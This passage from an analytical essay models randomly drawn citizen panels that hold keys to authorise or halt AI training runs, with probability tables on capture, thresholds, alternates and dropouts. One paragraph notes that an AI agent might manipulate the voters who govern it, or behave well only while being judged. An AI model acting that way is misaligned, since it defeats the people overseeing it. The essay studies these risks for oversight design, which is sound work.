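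A small pool calls for a different formula, because each seat the group wins leaves noticeably fewer of its members to win the next one. If the pool has *M* people and *G* of them belong to the group, the chance of exactly *j* seats is:

C(*G*, *j*) × C(*M* − *G*, *n* − *j*) / C(*M*, *n*)

This is the hypergeometric formula, which is exact for a simple draw from a pool of any size. For the example's pool of 1,428, it gives 12.7% and the simpler binomial formula gives 12.8%, so the binomial formula is good enough. In a pool of 60 with ten group members, the exact chance of blocking capture is 10.1%, but the binomial formula gives 12.5%. A common rule of thumb is to use the exact formula once the panel takes more than about a twentieth of the pool. This could happen in a small town, or in a national pool that quotas have divided into many small categories.

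### When more seats help

The table shows the chance of blocking capture when about three-quarters of the members must agree. The last column uses the group's share of the pool if only 2% of everyone else accepted.

| Seats | Keys needed | Seats needed to block | Pool share 4.8% | Pool share 9.8% | Pool share 16.8% | Pool share 28.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.1% | 7.8% | 19.9% | 44.6% |
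| 12 | 9 | 4 | 0.19% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 47.0% |
| 24 | 18 | 7 | 0.01% | 0.67% | 9.4% | 56.0% |
| 48 | 36 | 13 | under 0.01% | 0.05% | 5.0% | 65.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 26 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.3% | 76.3% |

Adding seats lowers the chance that a group with 16.8% of the pool can block the panel, but raises it for a group with 28.8%. With this threshold, blocking a large panel takes just over a quarter of the seats. The smaller group gets that many only if the draw over-represents it, and the larger group falls short only if the draw under-represents it. Both outcomes become less likely as the panel grows, because a larger panel's makeup tends to match the pool's more closely.

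If 80% of a movement's members accept and only 4% of other people do, the movement can make up a quarter of the pool with about 1.6% of the population. Beyond that point, enlarging the panel is a mistake, and the designer has to lower the threshold or persuade more people outside the movement to accept.

Rounding also affects these figures. A group needs four seats to block a 12-seat panel, which is a third of the seats, but 13 to block a 48-seat panel, which is only 27%, so the larger panel loses some of its advantage. If the 48-seat panel needed 33 keys instead of 36, a group would need 16 seats to block it, again a third. The chance that a group making up 16.8% of the pool wins enough seats to block would then fall from 5% to 0.4%.

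### How the threshold trades one kind of capture for the other

Requiring one more key makes authorising capture less likely and blocking capture more likely, but the two effects differ greatly in size. The table is for 12 seats and a group that makes up 16.8% of the pool.

| Keys needed | Chance of blocking capture | Chance of authorising capture |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8% | 1 in 730 |
| 8 | 3.8% | 1 in 6,000 |
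| 9 | 12.8% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 10 | 32.8% | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 11 | 62.4% | 1 in 33 million |
| 12 | 89.0% | 1 in 2 billion |

Suppose the designer fears two groups of this size, one that would approve everything and one that would reject everything. Raising the threshold from 8 keys to 9 increases the chance of blocking capture by nine percentage points and reduces the chance of authorising capture by 0.015 points. That is worthwhile only if authorising capture would do at least 600 times as much harm as blocking capture. To justify going from 9 keys to 10, it would have to do about 15,000 times as much.

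A factor of 600 is plausible if a captured panel could start a training run that ended in catastrophe, while a blocked panel would only delay a useful one. But if a regulator must also approve each run, a captured panel does much less harm, and the case for a high threshold weakens.

A unanimity rule is fragile even when everyone is honest. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, held an online election in which decrypting the result required all three trustees' keys. One trustee lost a key, so the society had to annul the election, Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports. heise online's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers had evidently thought collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The society is switching to a rule that requires only two of the three keys,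 according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). If each trustee had a 2% chance of losing a key, the old rule would fail 5.9% of the time and the new one 0.1%.

With more seats, a designer can lower the threshold and still be well protected against authorising capture. The table below gives the chance of blocking capture when the pool share is 16.8%, with the number of keys needed in brackets.

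| Seats | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6% (3) | 19.9% (4) | 19.9% (4) |
| 12 | 0.8% (7) | 3.8% (8) | 12.8% (9) |
| 24 | 0.02% (13) | 1.2% (16) | 9.4% (18) |
| 48 | under 0.01% (25) | 0.14% (32) | 5.0% (36) |
| 100 | under 0.01% (51) | under 0.01% (67) | 1.3% (75) |

Compared with the example panel, a panel of 24 that needs 16 keys reduces the chance of blocking capture from 12.8% to 1.2% and the chance of authorising capture from 1 in 70,000 to about 1 in 13 million.

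### Keys that permit computing and keys that stop it

In the design so far, nothing runs until enough members sign. The designer could instead let computing run by default and give members keys that stop it. Requiring nine keys would be cautious for starting a training run but dangerous for stopping one, because a group with four seats could keep a harmful run going by withholding its keys.

A cautious designer would let a small number of members stop a run. If four keys were enough to stop a run, the chances of capture would be the same as when nine keys are needed to start one, since four determined opponents could block the run under either rule. But members who do nothing count against a run when keys are needed to start it, and help it continue when keys are needed to stop it.

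Chips are better controlled by requiring permission to run than by sending orders to stop, because their owners can block those orders. Belfield describes a version called remote enforcement, in which a chip slows down or stops working unless it keeps receiving a signed certificate. A panel that issued these certificates would decide whether a run could start and whether it could continue, and the two decisions could require different numbers of keys.

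In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose such a pair of thresholds for AI agents already in use. People affected by an agent would commit tokens for or against it, and the agent would receive computing power only if support exceeded opposition by a set margin. The margin would be larger for starting the agent than for keeping it running, so that small shifts in opinion near the threshold would not repeatedly switch it on and off.

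A keyholder panel could copy this by requiring nine keys to start a run and seven to renew it. A group would then need six seats to halt a run already under way, and would have a 0.8% chance of getting them. The lower threshold would also make it harder to stop a run for good reasons, so it suits cases where an interruption is costly and the danger is modest. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their scheme, and want a separately certified safety limit to override popular support.

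Blocking capture would do the most damage under Buterin's plan for weekly signatures, because a refusal by any one of the three signatories would stop all the hardware the plan covers. *d/acc* (2025) argues that merely having the power to shut down hardware would do developers little harm until a crisis came, but this is true only if all three signatories sign reliably in ordinary weeks. If the example panel held one of the three signatures with a threshold of nine, there would be a 12.8% chance that four people could shut down the world's AI hardware by refusing to sign.

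### Drawing panels repeatedly

The 12.8% chance of blocking capture is for a single draw. If organisers draw ten panels independently from pools like this one, the chance that at least one is blocked is 1 − 0.872¹⁰, or about 75%. After five draws, the chance is about even. With 48 seats and 36 keys needed, ten draws would give a 40% chance of at least one blocked panel.

A designer still has reason to use fresh draws. Suppose ten training runs need a decision. If one panel rules on all of them, there is a 12.8% chance that a group can block all ten. If a new panel rules on each, the group has almost no chance of blocking all ten, though in both cases it can block 1.3 runs on average. A developer refused by a captured panel could also apply to the next one.

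Capture aimed at authorising a run is different, because a single captured panel could permit a run that does lasting damage. Ten draws raise the chance of at least one such panel from 1 in 70,000 to 1 in 7,000. Letting developers reapply as often as they like would add a larger risk. If each honest panel had a 10% chance of approving a bad application, the application would have a 65% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts. Developers should therefore have to change an application substantially before resubmitting it, and the next panel should see why the last one refused.

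An appeal would be a more controlled remedy. In *Strict voting threshold (e.g. 99%) instead of 2/3?*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, one participant suggests that a small committee should decide quickly under a very strict threshold. If it fails to agree, a larger committee of perhaps 400 would decide by a two-thirds majority. For keyholders, an application refused by the 12-seat panel could go to a new panel of 48 that needed 32 keys. The committed minority would then have about a 0.02% chance of blocking the application at both stages. The participant also proposes fining members of the small committee whom the larger one overrules. That would be a bad rule for citizens, who should be free to refuse an application without risking their savings.

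### How blockchains size their committees

The best-developed calculations of this kind come from blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by many computers without a central operator. Some blockchains choose committees of computers by lot to approve new entries. Their designers assume that an attacker controls part of the network and make the committees large enough that the attacker almost never gains control of one.

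Algorand, a cryptocurrency, selects computers at random, with chances proportional to the money their owners hold. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues, in *Algorand*, assume that honest users own at least 80% of the money. They chose committees of about 2,000 for most steps and 10,000 for the final one, with thresholds of 68.5% and 74%. For the smaller committees, this keeps the chance of a bad draw to 5 in a billion. The committee size needed grows as the honest share falls, and rises steeply as that share approaches two-thirds. A keyholder panel would also need many more seats as a group's share of the pool approached the fraction of seats needed to block.

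Ethereum has used smaller committees, with a target of at least 128 members. eth2book's *Part 2* calculates that a committee needs at least 109 members to limit the chance of an attacker with a third of the network winning two-thirds of the seats to about one in a trillion per draw. With 128 members, the chance is about 6 in a quadrillion. But these figures cover only authorising capture. If a committee of 128 had to reach a two-thirds majority by itself, the same attacker could block it about half the time. Ethereum avoids this problem because the network now counts the committees' votes together.

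The number of seats depends heavily on which kind of capture the panel is meant to prevent. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) considers an attacker with a quarter of the network and allows a failure about once in a million draws. Under those conditions, a committee needs more than 600 members if a third of them could break it, but only 80 if breaking it takes half. By the same standard, a keyholder panel with a three-quarters threshold would need a little over 500 seats to resist blocking by a group with 16.8% of the pool.

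Not every committee has to be that safe. Neuder argues in *Security Considerations and Spec Changes for a MAX_EFFECTIVE_BALANCE Increase* that Ethereum can tolerate an occasional captured committee when the worst result is a brief local disruption. A blocked keyholder panel would often be tolerable for the same reason, provided the developer could appeal.

Blockchains also need very low failure rates because they draw so many committees. *Wonderboom* (Avarikioti, Neiheiser and colleagues, 2026) examines the randomly chosen members who collect each Ethereum committee's votes, and who can leave out honest votes if all of them are dishonest. With a third of the network dishonest, the chance of this is about 1 in 69,000 for any one committee, almost the same as the example panel's chance of authorising capture. Ethereum draws about 460,000 committees a day, so the paper puts the chance of at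 least one such failure each day at 99.87%. A country that drew ten keyholder panels a year would expect to wait about 7,000 years for one that would authorise capture.

### Why people are harder to model than computers

Algorand's assumption about honest users is easier to defend than any assumption about a keyholder pool. To break it, an attacker would have to buy a fifth of the currency, which Gilad and colleagues compare with the 300,000 richest Americans conspiring together. But a group making up 1% of adults can become a sixth of a keyholder pool just by agreeing to serve more often than other people.

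Gilad and colleagues also assume that honest users run software without bugs, so honest computers follow the same rules, but honest people disagree. Suppose each open-minded member has an 85% chance of approving a good application, independently of the others. A panel of 12 such members would reach the nine approvals needed 91% of the time. If two of the 12 were committed opponents, which is the average in the example, nine of the other ten would have to approve, and the chance would fall to 54%. A group can therefore cause many good applications to fail without winning the four seats it would need to block them by itself.

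Secrecy is much easier for computers as well. In Algorand, each computer checks privately whether the lottery has picked it, reveals this only when it votes and then has no further role, so an attacker who learns who the members are is already too late. Most Ethereum committees also vote once and disband. The exception is the "sync committee", whose 512 members serve for about 27 hours and vote 8,192 times, according to eth2book. A keyholder who served for a year would give an attacker over 300 times as long as a sync committee member does.

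### When members persuade one another

The binomial formula counts only the seats a group wins in the draw, but keyholders would then spend days discussing an application, and a determined member might win over some of the others. If the group in the example could always persuade one colleague, it would need only three seats to block a run, and its chance of doing so would rise from 12.8% to 32.8%. If each of its seated members persuaded one colleague, two seats would be enough, and the chance would rise to 62.4%.

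These are bad cases chosen to show the range, since nobody has measured how many colleagues a committed keyholder would persuade. Discussion can also work against the group, because its members might make weak arguments and the other keyholders might become more careful after hearing them. Many members of the French climate convention changed their answers during its first months, which shows that people can be persuaded but not that fanatics are the ones who persuade them.

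Adding seats protects less against members persuading one another than against an unlucky draw. Spada and Peixoto point out that once members talk to each other, their views are no longer independent, so even a large assembly can go wrong as a whole. They compare an assembly to one group of patients in a medical trial. Running several groups and averaging the results reveals whether something peculiar happened in one of them, while adding patients to a single group does not. As far as they know, nobody has combined independent assemblies in this way, and they expect it to be difficult when each assembly writes its own proposals.

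Several keyholder panels would be easy to combine because each answers yes or no. Suppose three separate panels of 12 studied each application, each panel needed nine keys to approve it, and a run went ahead if two of the three approved. To stop a run, the committed minority would need enough seats to block two panels. The chance of that would be 4.5%, compared with 6.8% for a single panel of 36 that needed 27 keys. A persuasive member could also influence only 11 other people instead of 35. But staff would have to brief three panels and stop them from conferring.

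The AI industry might also try to persuade keyholders. Chandra and colleagues propose a scheme in which voters govern an AI agent, and they regard the risk that the agent will manipulate those voters as the scheme's central unsolved problem. This is partly because voters judge the agent by its past behaviour, and it may behave well because it is being judged. A model that a developer has not yet trained can't influence a keyholder panel, but the developer's existing models could write the application or answer members' questions about it. Members should get technical help from advisers and software that the applicant does not control.

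### Small samples and supermajorities

Even without a committed minority, 12 people are a poor sample of a country. Spada and Peixoto make this criticism of much larger bodies. The median assembly in the OECD's data has 40 members, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If 60% of the public supported a policy, support in the sample would usually fall between 45% and 75%. For a sample of 12, the margin is about 28 points. If 60% of the public favoured a training run, a perfectly random panel of 12 would have a majority against it about 16% of the time.

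Organisers sometimes defend small assemblies by requiring a supermajority, and several guides recommend that about 80% of members support a proposal. The argument is that if 80% of an assembly agree, most of the public probably would too, even if the sample is off by almost 30 points. On a panel of 12, an 80% rule would require ten keys, and the committed minority would have a 32.8% chance of getting at least three seats, enough to block a decision.

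Spada and Peixoto object that supermajority rules favour the status quo, encourage shallow agreement and may discourage members who expect to lose. They admit there is no evidence from assemblies that such rules make proposals less radical. For a keyholder panel, the bias towards the status quo is partly intentional. A high threshold makes refusal the default when keys are used to permit computing, which suits irreversible decisions, but it makes continuing the default when keys are used to stop computing.

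The bias is stronger than it may look. Suppose the panel is a perfect random sample of the public, and each member votes as they would have before any discussion. The table gives the chance that the panel approves a run.

| Public support for the run | 12 seats, 9 keys | 24 seats, 16 keys | 48 seats, 36 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 33% | 2% |

A run that 60% of people support would usually fail under all three rules. The 48-seat panel would almost always reject it, because support in a large sample is rarely far from 60% and the rule requires 75%. Adding seats to guard against capture therefore also makes the panel less likely to approve a run whose public support is below the threshold. If the public wants a run with 60% support to go ahead, the threshold has to be below 60%.

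Spada and Peixoto's most serious objection is that a supermajority cannot make up for people who are missing. A panel might vote 12 to 0 for the wrong decision because it has no members from a group that would have raised an important fact and changed everyone's mind. On a keyholder panel, the missing people might be those who would benefit most from a new AI system, or those who would lose their jobs to it. Staff should therefore find out which groups are absent and invite them to give evidence.

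*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025) measures a panel against the decision the whole population would reach if it could deliberate. By that standard, 12 seats are too few for any close question. Spada and Peixoto recommend defending sortition by the more modest aim of preventing capture, rather than by claims to represent the public. A panel of 12 can't represent 50 million adults, but an organised group may still find it harder to take over than a committee of volunteers or appointees.

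### What a larger panel costs

Large groups take longer to decide. Ethereum has almost a million validators, each a voting position backed by a deposit of its currency. Avarikioti and colleagues report that finalising a block of transactions takes about 15 minutes, mostly because there are so many signatures to collect and check. People are much slower, because everyone on a panel has to read the application and have a chance to ask questions. A group of 100 can't hold a single conversation, so it has to split into smaller groups, each with a moderator, and then share what each group has learned.

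Large panels are also more likely to leak. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of revealing a company's secrets or a colleague's name during a term. The chance of at least one leak is then 11% with 12 members, 38% with 48 and 63% with 100. Staff could show the most sensitive documents to only a few members, but the others would then have to rely on those few, who would be obvious targets for bribery.

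On the other hand, a large panel is harder to bribe. A sponsor would have to corrupt 13 members to block a panel of 48 that needed 36 keys. If each member had a 50% chance of reporting the offer, the sponsor would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of making all 13 offers without being reported. On a panel of 12 that needed nine keys, the sponsor would have to corrupt only four members, and the chance would be 1 in 16.

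For planned training runs, 24 seats and 16 keys would be a reasonable starting point. If a group makes up 16.8% of the pool, moving from 12 seats to 24 at a two-thirds threshold cuts the chance that it gets enough seats to block a run from 3.8% to 1.2%. Another 24 seats would cut that chance by only one more percentage point. Twenty-four keyholders can still meet in one room, and if each poses the same 1% risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 21%. If surveys suggested that one side held more than a quarter of the pool, the designer should lower the threshold towards a simple majority before adding more seats.

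## Replacing members who leave

In the running example, a group with three of the 12 seats cannot block a training run, because the other nine members can supply the nine keys a run needs. If one of those nine leaves and nobody takes the seat, only eight keys remain outside the group, so the group can block every run without gaining a member.

An empty seat affects blocking in the same way as raising a full panel's threshold by one key. The table assumes that the committed minority makes up 16.8% of the pool, that none of its members leave and that the threshold stays at nine.

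| Other members who have left | Seats the group needs to block | Chance that it has them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 12.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 32.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 62.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |

After four departures the panel cannot approve anything, whoever its members are, because only eight keys are left.

### Who leaves citizens' assemblies

Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined dropouts from three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people in insecure housing and people with the least education dropped out at the highest rates. Likely causes include illness, late changes at work and childcare that falls through, all of which are harder to overcome with little money. Some of these groups are also scarce among volunteers, so departures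 undo part of the balance that quotas create.

In six Australian assemblies, members' estimated chance of dropping out averaged between 12% and 21%, according to *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*. Such dropouts often happen on or around the first day. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 is a better guide to a keyholder's term because it met for more than a year. It had 99 seats and replaced 53 members between October 2016 and January 2018, including 20 who had never attended a meeting. Most left for personal reasons, such as illness or a change of job. At that rate, a panel of 12 would need about six replacements over 15 months, or four, not counting replacements for people who never attended.

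### Choosing alternates from past departures

Many organisers choose alternates, who stand by to replace members who leave. Some select an entire duplicate panel and pay its members to attend the first day. Others seat extra people from the groups they expect to lose. Assos and colleagues try to get the same protection from fewer people:

1. They estimate each member's chance of leaving from past assemblies, using the same kind of formula that Flanigan and colleagues used for the chance of accepting.
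2. A computer simulates 300 sets of departures by tossing a weighted coin for each member.
3. For a given set of alternates, it finds the best replacements after each simulated set of departures and measures how far the repaired panel misses its quotas.
4. It chooses the alternates with the smallest average miss.

The miss for each group is how many people it is above or below its quota range, divided by the quota's upper limit. If a panel should have three or four people under 30 but has only two, the miss is a quarter. Assos and colleagues prove that this measure tolerates errors in the estimates far better than checking only whether the panel meets every quota.

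In simulations, the method beat two simpler ones: choosing a scaled-down copy of the panel, and finding the closest match for each of the members most likely to leave. With half as many alternates as panel members, it did as well as an organiser who could pick from the whole pool after seeing who had left.

Those simulations assumed that the estimated chances of leaving were correct. Results were less clear when Assos and colleagues used the actual departures from the three American assemblies. Their method seemed to do best in one, but in the other two, a version that assumed everyone was equally likely to leave did better. One of those two lost only one member, so it provides little evidence. The evidence for choosing alternates as a set rather than one at a time is therefore stronger than the evidence that organisers can predict who will leave.

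A keyholder panel with a few wide quotas would gain little from this method. Assos and colleagues also warn that the method could make selection considerably easier to manipulate because it involves no lottery.

*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* instead proposes seating a panel that should still be balanced after some members leave. It treats the problem as a game in which organisers choose the panel and an imaginary opponent then chooses the most damaging departures. In five of the six Australian assemblies tested, its panels ended up closer to their intended size than panels built with a version of Assos and colleagues' method. Alternates still have an advantage, because organisers can choose among them after seeing who has left.

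Extra seats would also change the odds of a keyholder panel being captured. If organisers seated 14 people and still required nine keys, the committed minority would have a 2% chance of getting the six seats it needed to block a decision. Its chance of getting the nine seats needed to authorise one would rise from 1 in 70,000 to about 1 in 11,000. If two members then left, four seats would again be enough to block.

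### Departures that come together

Assos and colleagues assume that members leave independently, because people picked at random from a large population are unlikely to know one another. The assumption is reasonable when members leave because of illness or childcare. But a threat, a leak of members' names to the press or an unpopular decision would affect all the keyholders at once, even if they were strangers. Members with a fixed aim might be the most likely to stay, as Adelaide Aglietta's acceptance in Turin suggests.

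Suppose each open-minded member has a 15% chance of leaving during a year, committed members never leave, and empty seats stay empty. If departures are independent, the group has about a 49% chance of being able to block by the end of the year. Now suppose departures happen only after a scare, which has a one-in-four chance of occurring that year and gives each open-minded member a 60% chance of leaving. The average chance of leaving is still 15%, but the group's chance of being able to block falls to about a third because most years are quiet. After a scare, the group is almost certain to be able to block.

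Organisers who assumed that members leave independently would train too few alternates. For a panel with ten open-minded members, four alternates would be too few about 1% of the time if departures were independent, but 21% of the time if members left together. The alternates would also hear about the threat that made members leave. If 60% of the open-minded alternates withdrew as well, committed people would make up a third of the remaining alternates instead of a sixth. Even if enough alternates remained to fill every seat, the committed group would have a 61% chance of being able to block afterwards.

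*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* allows for linked departures in its theory, where an imaginary opponent can combine departures in any way, such as making a whole age group leave on the same day. The full calculation proved impractical, so in the experiments the opponent could change each person's chance of leaving, but members still left independently. Nobody has therefore tested how well the method copes with linked departures.

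The theory also assumes that each person's true chance of leaving stays within a set margin of the estimate. With a margin of 15 percentage points, someone with an estimated chance of 10% could have a true chance of up to 25%, but a murder might push it much higher. Widening the margin can harm balance, because overestimating the errors usually harmed it more than underestimating them.

Like quotas, both methods balance only recorded traits. A panel could therefore replace six open-minded members with people of the same ages and regions and still end up with enough committed members to block every run.

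### Alternates trained in advance

Trained alternates can fill a seat within a day. Under DC Courts' *Rule 24. Trial Jurors*, a court may appoint up to six alternates for a criminal trial. Alternates may not discuss the case with anyone until they replace a juror. If one joins after deliberations have begun, the jury must start over. A keyholder panel should do the same, so that the newcomer hears the arguments. But a member who expected to lose could then resign to force a restart, so the panel should allow only one restart per application.

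Under the same rule, alternates join in the order the court selected them. On a keyholder panel, a sponsor who learned that its agent was next in line would need to frighten away only one member. Drawing lots among the alternates each time a seat opens would be safer.

Alternates may also pay less attention if they do not expect to vote. In an American appeal published by FindLaw, a defendant argued that one juror might have done this, and the government replied that the claim was speculative. Organisers of a keyholder panel could avoid the problem by briefing 18 people and drawing the 12 who vote just before the decision. If three of the 18 were committed opponents and six of the others left, the remaining 12 would still include nine open-minded members, enough to approve a run. But 18 people would see the developer's secrets instead of 12.

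### A threshold that moves with the number serving

Lowering the threshold when members leave would stop vacancies from helping a group that wants to block, though how much protection this gives depends on the rule. The table compares a fixed threshold with one set at three-quarters of those serving, rounded up, and one that drops by one key for each vacancy.

| Members serving | Fixed at 9: seats to block | Three-quarters: keys needed | Three-quarters: seats to block | One fewer per vacancy: keys needed | One fewer per vacancy: seats to block |
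|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Because of rounding, the three-quarters rule gives no protection against the first departure. English juries have the same problem. Under the *Juries Act 1974*, ten jurors must agree on a majority verdict if 11 or 12 are serving, and nine if ten are serving. When the first juror leaves a jury of 12, the number who can block a majority verdict therefore falls from three to two.

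Lowering the number of keys required by one for each vacancy solves this, but makes it easier for the committed minority to approve a run by itself. After three departures, six keys would be enough instead of nine. The minority has about a 1 in 125 chance of holding six seats, compared with 1 in 70,000 for nine. A developer who wanted approval could gain by driving out members who opposed the run, and a corrupt official could lower the threshold by falsely recording members as having left. The threshold should therefore never fall while an application is under review, and an independent body should confirm each vacancy.

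### Fresh draws and a minimum number

A fresh draw restores the full panel, but it may come when few people outside the committed minority are willing to serve. If a scare cut their acceptance rate from 4% to 1% while 80% of the minority still accepted, each new member would have a 45% chance of belonging to the minority, up from 17%. Organisers could draw from the original pool instead of sending new invitations, but many of the open-minded people in it might also have changed their minds about serving.

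Replacing members in haste is also risky. RTÉ News reports that Ireland's assembly agreed to pay recruiters more for its December 2017 search for replacements because the search was late and complex. One recruiter in that search enlisted friends and family, though the higher pay may be unrelated.

If a keyholder panel filled vacancies only at scheduled draws, nobody could bring a draw forward by forcing a member to resign. *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy* (Chwalisz, 2019) describes a permanent citizens' council that uses scheduled draws in Ostbelgien, Belgium's German-speaking community. It replaces eight of its 24 members by lottery every six months. With a fixed schedule, a movement could still time its recruitment campaigns to the draws, and alternates would have to cover the months between them.

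Some bodies also have a minimum size. In Ireland, under the Law Reform Commission's *Juries Act 1976*, a jury trial normally continues after a juror leaves if at least ten remain. A keyholder panel with a similar minimum would hand its powers to another body before it shrank to one member who could block every run.

This gives anyone who prefers the other body a reason to create vacancies. Three committed members would be too few to block a run, but they could end the panel's authority by resigning together and leaving only nine people serving. The group has a 32.8% chance of holding three seats, so a badly chosen minimum could be easier to exploit than the threshold. The powers should pass to a standby panel from the same lottery, but only until the next scheduled draw. If the powers went to a regulator known to favour approval, developers would benefit from every resignation.

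For the example panel, six fully briefed alternates and a fixed threshold would be the best starting point. Scheduled draws could then replace alternates who had taken seats, and the standby panel would step in if many members left at once.

### One lottery and one set of checks

Any alternate may end up holding a key, so a sponsor would try to infiltrate through the alternates if their selection were less strict. Organisers should draw all 18 names in one lottery, check everyone and only then draw lots to decide who serves first. They should repeat the checks on jobs and payments when an alternate takes a seat, because an AI company could have hired that person since the first check.

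Ireland's Citizens' Assembly began in much this way. Interviewers recruited 99 members and 99 substitutes together, using closely matched quotas. The known breach came more than a year later, during the search for further replacements.

Replacing a member also means replacing their key. The chips must stop accepting the departing member's key before they accept the new one, or 13 people could sign for a panel of 12.

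### Signs of drift

A committed minority can gain seats on a panel even if organisers fill every seat properly. Suppose again that each open-minded member has an independent 15% chance of leaving, and that a random member of the original pool replaces each one who does. Because the minority's members never leave, its expected share of seats rises from 16.8% to 18.9%, and its chance of being able to block rises from 12.8% to about 18%.

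Ireland's assembly published how many replacements joined between meetings, the usual reasons for leaving and a list of all 152 past and present members. A keyholder panel could publish similar information without names. An independent overseer should track and report:

- how many members are serving, how many keys an approval needs and how many members could currently block one
- when each member left, the broad reason and how organisers chose the replacement
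- how the panel's ages, regions and education levels have changed since the first draw
- whether members who left had approved more applications than those who stayed.

Voting figures for a single departure could identify the person who left, so the overseer should combine figures from several panels before publishing them. This would also make the comparison more reliable, since one or two departures from a panel of 12 are weak evidence.

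The timing of departures can give an earlier warning. If each of 12 members has an independent 15% chance of leaving during a year, and alternates fill the gaps, two or more will leave in the same month in about one year in eight, and three or more in about one year in 170. After three departures in a month, the overseer should therefore privately interview those who left and ask whether anyone threatened or paid them. Until the interviews are finished, the panel should put off any decision that can wait.
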